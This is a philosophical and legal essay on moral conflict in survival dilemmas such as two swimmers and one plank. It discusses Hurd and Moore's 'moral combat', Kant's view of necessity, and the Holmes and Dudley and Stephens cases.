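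When Sophie's duties to her two children are equal, a defender can say that she should save either child and that the choice between them isn't a moral one. McConnell thinks this reply sounds false when the conflict is between two people. Sally and Frank would certainly see who gets the doll as a moral question, and so would an outsider with the power to decide it. The same is plainly true of who gets the plank.

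Another approach is to blame the conflict on earlier wrongdoing. Thomas Aquinas thought that a sound moral system could leave a wrongdoer with no innocent option, but never someone who had kept all its rules. This explains the conflict facing a man who knowingly makes two incompatible promises, but not the one between two swimmers who may have done nothing wrong before their ship hit a rock. McConnell adds that even a wrongdoer needs to know what to do next. If a theory is defective because it leaves people without clear guidance, it is defective however the conflict arose.

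The last attempt replaces the two duties with a single requirement that either Sally or Frank buy the doll. His first objection is that it may matter a great deal which of them buys it, because one duty may be much more important than the other. His second is that even when the duties are equal, a parent who comes home without the doll will feel that he has failed, and the other parent's success will hardly console him.

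That argument is weaker than the others. Like the army medic, the parent may be feeling regret rather than remorse. McConnell admits that the feeling proves nothing on its own, and asks opponents to explain why it seems so appropriate. In the plank case, whether remorse is appropriate may depend on the rule. Hecaton's wise man gives way as if he had lost a drawing of lots, and need not think he has failed. A father who follows "save your own child" and watches his child drown can hardly avoid thinking he has.

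### A duty only to try

Egoists and others can avoid much of the difficulty by changing what the rule requires. If each swimmer has a duty only to try to take the plank, both can do their duty, and the one who drowns won't have failed morally. Hospers's advice to Tom, Dick and Harry depends on the same change. McConnell describes this as a choice between a morality of trying and a morality of success. He favors the second but doesn't argue for it.

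One reason to agree with him is that many duties clearly concern results. Sally promised her daughter a doll, and if she comes home without one, she hasn't kept her promise, even if she has an excellent excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Erin Taylor also finds it implausible that morality requires only trying, though she grants that conflicts between people would cause no difficulty if it did.

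Even that concession may be too generous, because two duties to try can collide just as two duties to succeed can, unless the rule limits the means people may use. A swimmer's most effective way to try for the plank may be to stun his rival, who can then no longer try. If each swimmer has to try as hard as he can, the rule requires a fight that may drown them both. Calling the loser blameless is a reasonable judgment afterwards, but it gives neither swimmer a way to avoid the fight.

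### Social harmony as a matter of degree

McConnell concludes that any theory rich enough to contain most of the duties we recognize will produce some interpersonal conflicts in a world as crowded as ours. His literary example is Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which Antigone has a duty to her family and the gods to bury her brother, and Creon, the ruler of the city, has a duty to keep the peace and his word by preventing the burial. McConnell admits that this reading is too simple. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that Antigone and Creon each distort the morality of their city by considering only part of it. But she too suggests that a rich enough moral system has to give up some harmony.

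He still thinks that conflicts count against a theory. He distinguishes two senses of "condition of adequacy". A theory that fails a condition in the strong sense is false. Meeting a condition in the weak sense is an advantage, like low fuel consumption in a car, but a theory that fails the condition can still be the best available. Social harmony is a condition in the weak sense, and theories meet it to different degrees. Egoism does badly because conflicts of interest are everywhere, while other theories produce far fewer conflicts and are better in that respect. Taylor similarly concludes that moral theories should keep such conflicts to a minimum.

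This view is more plausible than treating every conflict between a rule's followers as a refutation of the rule. If a conflict in one shipwreck case could refute "save your own child", similar conflicts would refute nearly all ordinary duties. The view also explains the appeal of "whoever holds it first keeps it", which sets its followers against each other only when they arrive together or can't agree who came first.

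But the rules in the table should not be ranked by counting their conflicts. "Always yield", understood as letting go, would rank first even though everyone who shares it drowns. McConnell can accept this because he regards harmony as only one of many things to look for in a moral theory. In emergencies, another should surely be whether anyone survives.

### Parfit's two parents

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a different way in which a shared rule can work against the people who follow it. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. In one of his examples, two parents can't communicate, and each can either help his own child or give greater help to the other's child.

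Suppose each parent can spare either his own child one day of pain or the other's child two. If both follow the rule "put your own child first", each child is spared one day. If both help the other's child, each child is spared two days. But whatever the other parent does, each parent spares his own child an extra day by putting that child first. So both follow the rule, and each child suffers a day longer than if neither had. Both parents have then done worse by the rule's own standard, which is how well each parent's own child does.

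Parfit thought that common-sense morality, with its special duties to one's own family, was self-defeating in such cases and that its defenders should revise it. Under the revised rule, parents should all help each other's children when nearly everyone's children would do better as a result. This rule still serves the aim that made the parents want to put their own children first.

No revision of their rule can help the two fathers at the plank as much as one can help Parfit's parents. The fathers follow nearly the same rule as the parents, but the plank can carry only one child. If each father tries to save the other's child, one child still drowns, or both do if the fathers obstruct each other. Whatever rule they adopt, at least one father will completely fail to achieve his aim.

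The two cases also fail in different ways. Parfit's parents can both do exactly what their rule requires, so they have no interpersonal moral conflict, but obeying it harms them. The swimmers who follow "save yourself" can't both succeed. Their rule isn't self-defeating in Parfit's sense, because both would have drowned if both had let go. A swimmer who wins the fight does better than that, and neither does worse if the plank sinks.

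Parfit's point becomes relevant again if the swimmers compare their chances before either reaches the plank. Suppose they are equally strong and one fight in five drowns them both. Each then has a 40 percent chance of surviving a fight. A peaceful method that gave them equal chances and always saved one of them would raise this to 50 percent. At that stage, both would gain by giving up "save yourself", just as Parfit's parents would gain by giving up "put your own child first". But once the method had picked a survivor, the other swimmer would have to keep to the agreement and drown.

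## Can both people be right to fight for the plank?

An agreement made in advance would improve both swimmers' chances, but most shipwrecked people have never made one. Suppose two swimmers reach the plank at the same moment and each tries to push the other off. In *Two Men on a Plank*, Finkelstein (2001) uses this case to ask whether two people can have equal and conflicting rights to something each needs to survive and, if so, whether each may try to keep the other from using it.

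Most writers on rights have assumed that rights can't conflict. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Conflicts of Rights* (2002), Finkelstein objects that this assumption fits badly with constitutional tradition and ordinary speech. Smet, who writes about conflicts between human rights, compares the plank case to that of a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker's right to life presumably outweighs the owner's property right. In the plank case, both people appeal to the right to life, so neither claim outweighs the other.

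Philosophers and lawyers have given three main answers. Some say both swimmers may fight and neither wrongs the other. Others say only one of them can be in the right. Still others say neither may attack, even if both then drown.

### A liberty for both

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people living without a government have a natural right to all things, which means two people can both have a right to the same plank. Eggers argues in *Hobbes Kant and the universal right to all things* that this is not contradictory, because Hobbes meant only a liberty-right, or naked liberty. Having a liberty-right to the plank means having no duty to leave it alone, and this can be true of any number of people at once.

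The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave this idea its standard form in 1913. He called such a liberty a privilege and distinguished it from a claim-right. If I have a privilege to take the plank, you have no claim-right that I leave it, but you may still be free to stop me. Moore and Hurd (2020), in *Moral Combat*, take an example from Hohfeld's follower Arthur Corbin. In wartime, a neutral shipowner may carry contraband to one side, and the other side may seize it on the way. Each has a privilege, and neither wrongs the other by using it.

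Moore and Hurd also mention two writers who thought that ordinary morality or law doesn't apply to the plank case. Francis Bacon said that only the law of nature governs such cases. In the twentieth century, Bernard Williams suggested that they lie beyond morality, so questions of duty and permission don't arise.

But a liberty to take the plank doesn't by itself include a liberty to push someone off it. Two guests at a buffet are both free to take the last dessert, and neither has to step aside for the other, but neither may knock the other down to get it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the general duties that limit such contests, like the duty not to assault people, a "perimeter" around our liberties. If these duties still apply in the water, the swimmers may race for the plank but not fight over it, and if they reach it at the same time, the race doesn't settle who gets it.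 Anyone who claims that both may fight therefore also has to show that the duty not to kill has lapsed. Hobbes could say that it had because he thought people had no such duties to one another outside a state, but a writer who thinks they do needs some other reason.

### A right for one, or for neither to attack

The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that genuine rights can never conflict, so at most one swimmer can have a right to the plank. He says something similar about freedom, in an example quoted on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete in the 1990 Wimbledon tennis championship, but he argues that they can't both have been free to win it.

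This answer works well when something other than need distinguishes the two people, as in Rabbi Akiva's case, where one traveller owns the flask. When two swimmers reach the plank at the same time, it implies that at least one of them has no right to the plank, but it offers no way to tell which. Possibly neither swimmer has a right to it.

The American judge Benjamin Cardozo thought that nobody in an overloaded lifeboat may throw anyone else out. "There is no rule of human jettison," he wrote. He hoped that some passengers would choose to jump, and accepted that if too few did, everyone might drown. On this view, everyone in the boat has a claim-right against being attacked. These rights don't conflict, because everyone can respect them all by sitting still.

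### Hurd's correspondence thesis

In *Moral Combat*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1999) argued that the best moral theory never makes one person's moral success depend on another's moral failure. She was responding to the common belief that a citizen may have a moral duty to break an unjust law while a judge has a moral duty to punish the citizen for it. Her article with Michael Moore, also titled "Moral Combat", defends her view and applies it to the plank.

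Her central claim is the correspondence thesis, which holds that if an act is justified, others are not justified in preventing it. So if one swimmer is right to take the plank, the other is wrong to stop him. The thesis is about what is actually right, not what people may reasonably believe. Under a rule of first come, first served, two swimmers who each sincerely think they touched the plank first may both be reasonable, but they can't both be right to take it.

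Hurd's reason is that an act can't be both right and wrong. Like Baier's similar premise about duties, this assumes too much. Taking the plank and stopping someone from taking it are different acts, so a person can call both right without calling either one both right and wrong.

Moore and Hurd distinguish three forms of moral combat. It is strong if one person has a duty to do something that another has a duty to prevent. It is weak if both have only a permission, as when each swimmer may throw the other off the plank. It is mixed if one has a duty and the other a permission. For example, a man might be permitted to save himself by throwing a child off the plank, while the child's mother has a duty to stop him.

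These definitions are narrower than McConnell's. Two mothers are in moral combat only if one has a duty to prevent what the other has a duty to do. It isn't enough that each has a duty to save her child and only one of them can. Moore and Hurd rejected a suggestion from Peter Westen, another legal scholar, that each mother might have a duty only to try. They answered with Yoda's line from *Star Wars* that there is no try.

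Their main objection to moral combat is that it would be unfair. They imagine a malevolent Greek god who designs morality for his own amusement. He could give each person contradictory duties, so that everyone fails whatever they do. If he found that too crude, he could give each person duties they could fulfill only if someone else failed to fulfill theirs. People who sincerely wanted to do right would then have to fight each other like gladiators.

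Moore and Hurd have a further argument for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are for everyone. Who brings about a result shouldn't affect how good it is, so it is hard to see how one person could be right to cause it and another right to prevent it. But Moore and Hurd aren't strict consequentialists. They accept that some duties are agent-relative, like a mother's duty to her own child, and they admit that nothing in such a morality rules out moral combat. The remaining objection, from unfairness, gives us a reason to hope that morality contains no moral combat but doesn't prove it.

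### Soldiers, gladiators and boxers

They therefore look for a real fight in which both sides are in the right, and say they can't find one. Two boxers try to hit each other and block each other's punches, but each has consented to the fight and so released the other from the ordinary duty not to hit him. In a war with one just side, only the soldiers on that side may kill, though ignorance or coercion may excuse the others. If neither side has a good reason to fight, nobody may kill. They say the same about gladiators forced into the arena. A gladiator who kills to stay alive may have an excellent excuse, but he isn't in the right.

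Moore and Hurd disagree about innocent aggressors. Suppose that a man fires a gun at you, wrongly believing that it is loaded with blanks. Moore says that you may shoot him to save yourself and that he may not resist, because his action created the danger. Hurd thinks you may not shoot him, though others might excuse you. They agree that there is no moral combat, but Moore thinks you are in the right and Hurd thinks the man is. The correspondence thesis thus implies that you can't both be in the right, but it doesn't settle which of you is.

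In *Conflict of Rights and the Outbreak of the First World War*, Katz (2001) takes the opposite view. He argues that conflicts in which everyone is within their rights are common in ordinary morality, and he thinks the First World War may have begun as one. After a Serb from Bosnia assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria threatened Serbia, and Russia mobilized its army to reassure the Serbs. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia finished its slower mobilization, so Germany couldn't safely wait. A government could defend each of these steps as a reasonable precaution, even though each made another government less safe.

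The war is a poor test of Hurd's thesis, though. The governments were guessing at each other's intentions, so she could reply that several of them had reasonable beliefs without being in the right. Germany also then invaded neutral Belgium, which had threatened nobody. The plank case has neither complication, since the swimmers know all the relevant facts and neither has done anything wrong.

### Two mothers and two infants

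In Moore and Hurd's version of the plank case, two mothers are each holding an infant, and the plank can support only one infant and neither adult. A swimmer may be free to give up his own life, but Moore and Hurd assume that a mother has a duty to save her child. Each mother might try to put her own child on the plank, push the other child off, or even hold the other child under water until it lets go. She might also try to stop the other mother from doing any of these things. If each mother had a duty to do all of this, they would be in strong moral combat at every step.

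Suppose one infant is already on the plank when the second mother arrives. She can't save her child by putting it there too, because both infants would drown. So only the first mother is in the right. The second has no duty or permission to add her child, though she may have an excuse, and the first may stop her.

If the second infant gets onto the plank anyway, what the first mother may do depends on how it got there. If the child climbed up or helped its mother, it is an innocent aggressor, and Moore would allow the first mother to throw it off. If its mother simply put it there, it has done nothing, and for the moment the first mother may not remove it, even though she could have kept it off a minute earlier. Moore and Hurd explain that keeping a child away from what would save it allows the child to die, whereas pushing it into the sea kills it.

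Now suppose the mothers arrive together and both put their infants on the plank. Neither is an aggressor, since each has only done her duty. Neither may throw the other's child off, and each may stop the other from doing so. Moore and Hurd conclude that there is still no moral combat, but they acknowledge that if both mothers do what they ought, both infants will die. Cardozo could hope that a passenger would volunteer to jump, but a mother can't volunteer her child, because her duty is to save it.

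The mothers still have an interpersonal moral conflict in McConnell's sense. If each has a duty to save her child, and not just to try, at least one of them will fail in her duty. Moore and Hurd's complaint about the malevolent god also applies, since one mother can succeed only if the other fails, even though neither has a duty to attack.

Finally, the plank is sinking and both infants are about to drown. Moore and Hurd have argued elsewhere for an exception that permits killing someone who is about to die anyway if this does enough good. For instance, a mountaineer may cut the rope below him if the climbers hanging from it will otherwise drag everyone off the cliff. Either infant could still live if the other were gone, whereas those climbers will die whatever the mountaineer does. Moore and Hurd compare the infants' case to Sophie's choice and conclude that the exception still applies.

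On their view, once it is clear that neither mother will yield and that both infants are about to drown, each mother no longer has a duty to save her own child or a duty not to obstruct the other mother. Each then has a naked liberty to throw the other's child off, to protect her own, and to resist the other mother's attempts to stop her. But if one infant is too weak to survive even with the plank to itself, the stronger child's mother has a duty to throw the weaker one off, and the weaker child's mother has a duty to let her.

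### The proof and its fourth step

Moore and Hurd also offer a formal proof that strong moral combat is impossible. The version below condenses the last few steps. X and Y are the two mothers, and Ax is X's act of placing her child on the plank. "X OB Y" means that X has a duty to Y, "X PE Y" means that X has a permission with respect to Y, and "~" means "it is not the case that".

| Step | In symbols | In words | Basis |
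|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X OB Y (Ax) | X has a duty to place her child on the plank | Assumption |
| 2 | If X OB Y (Ax), then X PE Y (Ax) | If X has a duty to do it, she is permitted to do it | Standard logic of duties |
| 3 | X PE Y (Ax) | X is permitted to place her child on the plank | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | If X PE Y (Ax), then Y OB X (Y not prevent Ax) | If X is permitted to do it, Y has a duty not to prevent it | Hurd's account of permission |
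| 5 | Y OB X (Y not prevent Ax) | Y has a duty not to prevent it | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | ~[Y OB X (Y not prevent Ax) and Y OB X (Y prevent Ax)] | Y can't have a duty to prevent it and a duty not to | Standard logic of duties |
| 7 | ~Y OB X (Y prevent Ax) | Y has no duty to prevent it | Steps 5 and 6 |

If the assumption in step 1 is true, Y can't have a duty to stop X, so strong moral combat never occurs. Starting from step 3 gives the same result for the mixed case in which X has only a permission. Weak moral combat is even easier to rule out, because if X's permission gives Y a duty not to interfere, Y can't also be permitted to interfere.

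The proof depends on step 4, which turns one person's permission into another person's duty. Hohfeld would accept the first three steps but not this one. For him, X's permission means only that she has no duty to refrain, which implies nothing about what Y may do. The standard logic behind step 2 also supports only this weaker kind of permission. Step 4 needs a protected permission, one that imposes a duty on others. Moore and Hurd deliberately build this protection into their notion of permission, and they cite Kant and Steiner in support. But a reader who thinks that both mothers could have a duty to fight has no reason to grant that a duty always comes with this protection. The proof assumes Hurd's idea of permission, so it can't show that the idea is correct.

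The symbols also obscure whom each duty is owed to. Step 1 treats X's duty to save her child as owed to Y, the rival mother, but it is more natural to think that X owes it to the child. If so, it follows at most that X is permitted, with respect to her child, to save the child, and step 4 no longer gives Y any duty.

Moore and Hurd themselves rely on this kind of distinction in their example of Alvin, who makes a defamatory speech. They say Alvin has a duty to his victim not to speak but is permitted to speak as far as everyone else is concerned, so other people must not stop him. They could repair the proof by reading every duty in it as a duty all things considered, regardless of whom it is owed to. But Alvin has such a duty not to speak, so they could no longer use the distinction to explain why others must let him.

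### Does a naked liberty remove the conflict?

While each mother has a duty to save her child, neither may agree to any arrangement that might give the plank to the other. If those duties lapse and each has only a liberty to save her child, they may make such an agreement, and Moore and Hurd count this as an advantage of their view. Neither mother is then bound to fight to the end, and the one who loses her child hasn't failed in a duty.

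But the fight can go on exactly as before, since each mother may still try to throw the other's infant into the sea, and each may resist. Someone who believed in weak moral combat would say that both were permitted to fight. Moore and Hurd avoid saying this by reserving the word "permitted" for protected permissions. At the last moment, their answer is the same as Hobbes's and Bacon's, which Moore and Hurd more or less acknowledge when they write that it takes them longer than Bacon to get there.

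It is also hard to see why the duties should lapse. Moore and Hurd begin by calling it implausible that a mother's duty to rescue her child could lapse because another mother has an equally strong duty. Yet on their view it does lapse when both infants are about to drown, which is when her child needs her most. They could reply that the danger ends the duty, not the rival duty. But if only one infant were in the water, the danger would make its mother's duty more urgent.

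Naked liberties raise another problem. Moore and Hurd say that such liberties have no moral significance, and illustrate them with the last dessert at a buffet. They refuse to treat war as a contest of naked liberties because killing people isn't "morally inert" as choosing a dessert is. But drowning an infant is surely no more inert than shooting a soldier. If gladiators do wrong by killing each other to survive, it is unclear why a mother who drowns someone else's child does no wrong. The best explanation is probably that at least one infant will die in any case, but the same may be true of two gladiators whose captors will let only one leave the arena.

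Hurd's logic has difficulty allowing for naked liberties, which are liberties to do something that others are free to prevent. Under this logic, a mother has no duty to refrain from an act if and only if the other mother has a duty not to prevent it. So if X has no duty to leave Y's child on the plank, Y has a duty not to stop X from throwing the child off. But in the last stage, Y is supposed to be free to stop X.

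In *Friendly Combat Over Moral Combat*, Hurd (2020) says that the correspondence thesis doesn't apply where people have only liberties. Their acts are then amoral, and "they do no wrong, but they also do no right." This avoids the contradiction, but it limits the proof to situations where duties and protected permissions still apply, so the proof no longer covers the moment when both infants are about to drown.

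So changing duties to liberties removes part of the conflict and only redescribes the rest. The mothers are no longer morally required to fight, but they are still free to, and they have no guidance about how to stop.

### Roles, cultures and incommensurable values

In the 2020 article, Hurd also answers three arguments that moral combat is common. One is that people in different roles have different moral reasons, so a judge and a protester may each be right to oppose the other. Vinicius Faggion, who also rejects this view, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of it.

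On the weak version, a judge may look beyond her role when this serves the purpose of having judges, such as doing justice in each case. Hurd and Faggion reply that her reasons then come entirely from that purpose and the role adds none. On the strong version, a role supplies all the reasons that count for the person in it. Faggion treats this version as a kind of moral relativism. Hurd thinks that is unfair to its best defenders, who could hold that such reasons are objective facts. To answer them, she refers mainly to her book and her article with Moore.

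Being a mother also looks like a role, and it gives each woman on the plank a special duty to her own infant. Hurd accepts that people can have agent-relative reasons. For example, someone whose project is to climb a mountain has a reason to climb it that other people lack. Hurd denies that roles create reasons in a similar way. But if a mother's duty to her own child counts as an agent-relative reason, it can bring her into conflict with another mother whether or not anyone calls motherhood a role.

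Ronaldo Macedo and Saulo Matos argue from relativism. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that moral requirements depend on a shared "form of life", so people from different cultures can each be right to thwart the other. Hurd replies that one moral principle can require different acts in different circumstances. For example, love may justify helping a dying person to die where no medicine can relieve her agony, but it requires giving her painkillers where good ones exist. In neither place would two people both be right to thwart each other. Hurd grants that moral combat follows trivially if what is right depends on what people or groups believe.

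Even if Macedo and Matos are right, their argument doesn't settle the plank case, since two swimmers with the same rule may well come from the same village. Hurd's discussion of customs is more relevant. She points out that a convention can make a previously optional act right, as when everyone starts driving on the same side of the road. If people with different conventions meet, they should look for a solution that is obvious and good for both. Drivers can find one because they all want to avoid a crash. The swimmers could also find a convention, but one of them will drown whichever they choose.

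Thomas Bustamante and Thiago Decat base their argument on incommensurable values, which are neither equal nor better or worse than one another. In their example, Mary devotes her life to science and wants to do research on human embryos, while Jane devotes hers to religion and wants to protect them. If neither way of life is better, it seems both women may be right to pursue aims that can't both succeed.

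Hurd doubts that incommensurable values exist. She argues that people agonize over whether to become a nurse or an environmental activist because they think one choice may be better. If the values were incommensurable, people could just as well flip a coin. She also objects that Bustamante and Decat, like relativists, treat an act as right merely because someone has chosen it.

Hurd's other reply is that Mary and Jane have either protected permissions or liberties. If their permissions are protected, each has a duty not to interfere with the other, so they can't both be permitted to interfere. If they have only liberties, they may thwart each other without doing wrong, but their choices are amoral, so their conflict is not moral combat. She and Moore end their discussion of the plank case with the same argument. Bustamante and Decat object that choices about what matters most in a person's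 life can hardly be amoral. Hurd answers that the values are moral but morality is indifferent to the choice between them.

That answer gives a more sympathetic reading of the mothers' naked liberty. Both infants' lives matter enormously and equally, but how the mothers decide between them, and whether either child survives, can still matter morally. A fight may drown both infants, while a peaceful choice would save one, so the mothers have a strong reason not to fight even if neither child has a better claim to the plank.

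## Is killing to survive a shipwreck permitted, or wrong but excusable?

Hurd could call a fight between two naked liberties amoral, but a court that tries the survivor has to convict or acquit him. Francis Bacon thought it should acquit. He wrote that if one man is keeping afloat on a plank and another pushes him off to save his own life, the killing is "justifiable". The judges in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, an English murder case of 1884, quoted this opinion and rejected it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held in his *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that the killer does wrong but that no court should punish him.

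### Kant's shipwrecked man

Kant denied that there is a right of necessity, which would allow a person in mortal danger to kill someone who is doing him no harm. In his example, one shipwrecked man has already saved himself on a plank, and another pushes him off to save his own life. Kant considered an act rightful if it could coexist with everyone's freedom under a law that applies to all, and killing a harmless person fails that test.

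Kant then asked what a criminal law against the killing could achieve. Without the plank, the man will certainly drown. The worst a court can do to him for taking it is execute him, which is no worse than drowning and much less certain. Even if half of all such killers were executed, a man who pushed the other off would have an even chance of living, compared with none if he obeyed the law. The threat can't influence him, so Kant concluded that the deed is unpunishable, though not blameless.

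This reasoning applies only in extreme danger. The threat of execution could still deter a man who is only cold and wet from pushing someone off a raft. The reasoning also can't show that the killing was right. Noti (2018), in *The Uplifted Knife*, argues that it is immoral to punish people for emergency acts that no legal threat could have affected, and bases the American "choice of evils" defense, which treats the act as justified, on this claim. Kant's label fits the argument better, because the threat of execution would be just as useless against a man who drowned five people to save himself, and few would call that justified.

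### Why must a threat be able to work?

The passage has puzzled Kant's readers because he also insisted that every murderer must die and that punishment must never be merely a means to some other good. Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant's Legal Philosophy*, finds at least four killings that Kant exempted from the death penalty: the plank case, murders with too many culprits to execute, a mother's killing of her illegitimate child, and a death in a duel.

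The philosopher Arthur Ripstein defended Kant in 2005 by reading his argument as one about the logic of threats. Marshall, in *Life or Death on a Plank* (2005), sets out Ripstein's reading and replies to it. For Ripstein, what a particular drowning man thinks or feels doesn't matter. A threat of punishment has to give a reason for acting differently, and the state can't threaten anything both worse and more certain than drowning. One sailor might fear a trial more than drowning, but courts don't hold trials to influence people who happen to fear them.

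Ripstein extended the argument to a parent who breaks the law to save a child, by treating the parent's act as if it were the child's. On that view, the two fathers at the plank would not be punishable either.

Marshall accepts the logic of threats but questions two assumptions behind it. The first is that the two deaths are equally bad. A man might think it worse to be executed for wrongdoing than to drown in an accident, because dying that way is shameful even if nobody hears of it. The second is that criminal law may appeal only to fear of penalties. If it may also appeal to honor or decency, it can still give the drowning man a reason to leave the plank alone. Marshall suspects that Ripstein's account depends on facts about human motives after all, since a threat can deter people only by appealing to something they care about.

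Her other, more fundamental objection is that if the law can give the man no reason to act one way or the other, it is odd to say that he has broken it and has an excuse. It would be more accurate to say that he is outside the law's jurisdiction, though he may still deserve moral criticism.

Campbell (2024) argues in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse* that Ripstein still has to explain why a legal threat must be able to guide action. Campbell's explanation draws on Onora O'Neill's argument that a principle gives people reasons only if they can follow it. Lawmakers therefore have to consider the general capacities and weaknesses of the people they address. The threat of punishment can't bring most people to let themselves drown, so the law gives them no authoritative reason to obey in this situation, and the state may not punish them for disobeying. Respect for the moral law could still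 have stopped the man from killing, so he remains culpable.

*Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) also takes Kant to hold that the killer is guilty but should go unpunished, and calls his argument for this "curious". Ripstein and Campbell agree with that verdict on the killer, but Ripstein derives the requirement that threats must work from what a threat is, while Campbell derives it from what gives a state authority over ordinary human beings.

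The difference matters for Kant's other exceptions. Execution is plainly worse than disgrace for most people, so comparing the two evils can't explain why Kant spared the duellist. Campbell can say that a man whose whole society will despise him for refusing a duel also finds the law impossible to follow. But Campbell's view is more vulnerable to Marshall's objection. If the law has no authority over the man in the water, he can be condemned only on moral grounds, and it is unclear in what sense he has committed a crime.

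### What the other man may do

Whether the killing is justified or only excused matters far more to the intended victim than to a survivor who goes free either way, because in many legal theories a person may resist an act that is merely excused but not one that is justified.

Suppose the attacker is justified and his permission is protected. The man on the plank must then let himself be pushed into the sea, and a fisherman who rows up must not help him stay on. But once the two men have changed places, the one now in the water is in mortal danger, so he may push the other off, and the other must submit. The plank would keep changing hands until one of them was too tired to go on, much as Lieberman feared for the travellers' flask.

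If the attacker is only excused, the man on the plank may hold on and fight back, and the fisherman may help him. The law then favors one man even though it may punish neither. (Bacon might have meant only that the attacker has a naked liberty. In that case the man on the plank could resist too, but he couldn't complain that the attack wronged him.)

This works because one man already has the plank. Like Moore and Hurd's two mothers, two swimmers who grab it at the same moment may not attack each other, but each may repel an attack. The swimmer who strikes first is in the wrong. If they strike together, each is both attacker and defender, so we can't use the label to tell them apart.

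### The longboat of the William Brown

The best-known American case concerns an overcrowded lifeboat. In 1841, the ship William Brown hit an iceberg 250 miles from land while sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the crew and about half of the passengers escaped in two small boats, and the other 31 passengers went down with the ship. The larger boat leaked from the start. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rising sea, the crew began to throw people overboard. They killed sixteen, all of them passengers. The next morning, the weather cleared and a passing ship rescued everyone left.

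The authorities could find only one of the sailors in Philadelphia, Alexander Holmes, and charged him with manslaughter. The report of the trial, *United States v. Holmes*, records that he had acted on the mate's orders. His lawyers claimed that the crew's way of choosing was kinder than a lottery, because it kept husbands and wives together and spared the women.

The prosecution denied that sailors could "make jettison of human beings, as of so much cargo". It argued that if some people had to die, the crew should have warned everyone in the boat and let them agree on how to choose. The defense replied that people draw lots over food, when they have time, but that nobody has ever done it at midnight in a sinking boat. It also ridiculed the idea that the crew should have waited until they were about to die, when it would have been too late to save anyone. It argued that the wreck had returned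 everyone to a state of nature, in which a sailor owed a passenger no more than any drowning man owes another.

Justice Henry Baldwin rejected this last argument. He told the jury that sailors keep their duty to passengers even in a lifeboat, because facing the dangers of the sea is their job. The boat needed enough sailors to handle it, but any others had to face death before a passenger did.

Baldwin applied the same distinction to the plank. Two sailors may lawfully fight over a plank that can save only one of them, because neither owes the other more than he is owed. But a sailor may not take the plank from a passenger who is on it. This rule settles every conflict between a sailor and a passenger, but it leaves conflicts between two sailors unsettled, giving them the same liberty to fight that Hobbes would have.

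Baldwin also required people in equal positions who can see death coming to consult one another and settle on a method that gives each of them an equal chance. He knew of no statute or precedent that prescribed a method, but noted that writers agreed on drawing lots when a crew has run out of food. He considered drawing lots the fairest method, and partly an appeal to God.

A lottery does take time, as the defense argued, but the crew had spent a day in a leaking, overloaded boat before the killing began. Baldwin also observed that the mate, when he parted from the captain, had thought drawing lots would be the proper method if the boat couldn't carry everyone. In any case, a lottery that included sailors and passengers on equal terms would have conflicted with Baldwin's rule that spare sailors be sacrificed first.

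The jury convicted Holmes and recommended mercy. He could have received three years in prison and a fine of $1,000, but Baldwin sentenced him to six months and a fine of $20.

### Dudley and Stephens

In July 1884, the crew of an English yacht were adrift in an open boat, probably more than a thousand miles from land. They were the captain, Thomas Dudley, two seamen, Edwin Stephens and Brooks, and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. *Regina v Dudley and Stephens* (2024), a summary of the case, reports that on the eighteenth day, after seven days without food and five without water, Dudley proposed drawing lots to decide who should die to feed the others. Brooks refused, and nobody asked Parker. Dudley and Stephens then spoke of their families and decided it would be better to kill the boy, who was the weakest and only half conscious. They killed him, and all three men survived.

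The jury reported only the facts and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. It found that the men would probably have died if they hadn't eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. According to *Dudley Stephens excerpts*, the jury also found that, even if someone had to die, there was "no greater necessity for killing the boy" than for killing one of the men.

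Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment for all five judges, held that the killing was murder. He said that the only private necessity English law recognized as a justification for killing was self-defense against violence, and Parker had threatened nobody. He cited the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who held that a man whose attacker will spare him only if he kills an innocent bystander ought to die himself instead. Hale had also denied that hunger excuses theft, so he would hardly have accepted it as a reason for murder.

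Coleridge's main practical objection was that a defence of necessity would let the killer judge his own case. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. He also asked how anyone could compare the value of two lives, and whether strength or intellect should count. Hecaton's advice to save the more valuable man seems open to the same objection, though his wise man weighs the two lives in order to give up his own, unlike Dudley and Stephens, who were deciding whether to kill Parker.

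Coleridge didn't have to decide whether a lottery would have helped the men, since they never held one. He mentioned an American ruling, Holmes, that sailors may not throw passengers overboard. He thought the decision was correct but called its reason "somewhat strange", because he took the reason to be that the people in the boat should have voted by ballot. This describes Holmes poorly, since Baldwin relied mainly on the sailors' duty to their passengers and recommended drawing lots, not voting. Coleridge's own reasoning gives little support to either method, because if nobody may kill a harmless person out of necessity, it makes no difference how the killers choose him.

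Grove, another of the judges, supplied an argument too late for the judgment. If two of the men could rightly kill Parker, then two of the three survivors could later kill the third, and the stronger of the last two could kill the weaker, so three people might die to give the fourth a chance of rescue. This is a good objection to letting the strong choose who dies, since the strongest man is never at risk of being chosen. It is a weaker objection to drawing lots, which could also kill three of the four but would expose each of them to the same danger.

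Coleridge didn't quite settle the plank case. He said Bacon's opinion might be true in many conceivable circumstances, and denied only the broad claim that a man may save himself by killing an innocent neighbor. He also said that judges should declare the law and leave mercy to the Crown. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, as the law required, and the Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

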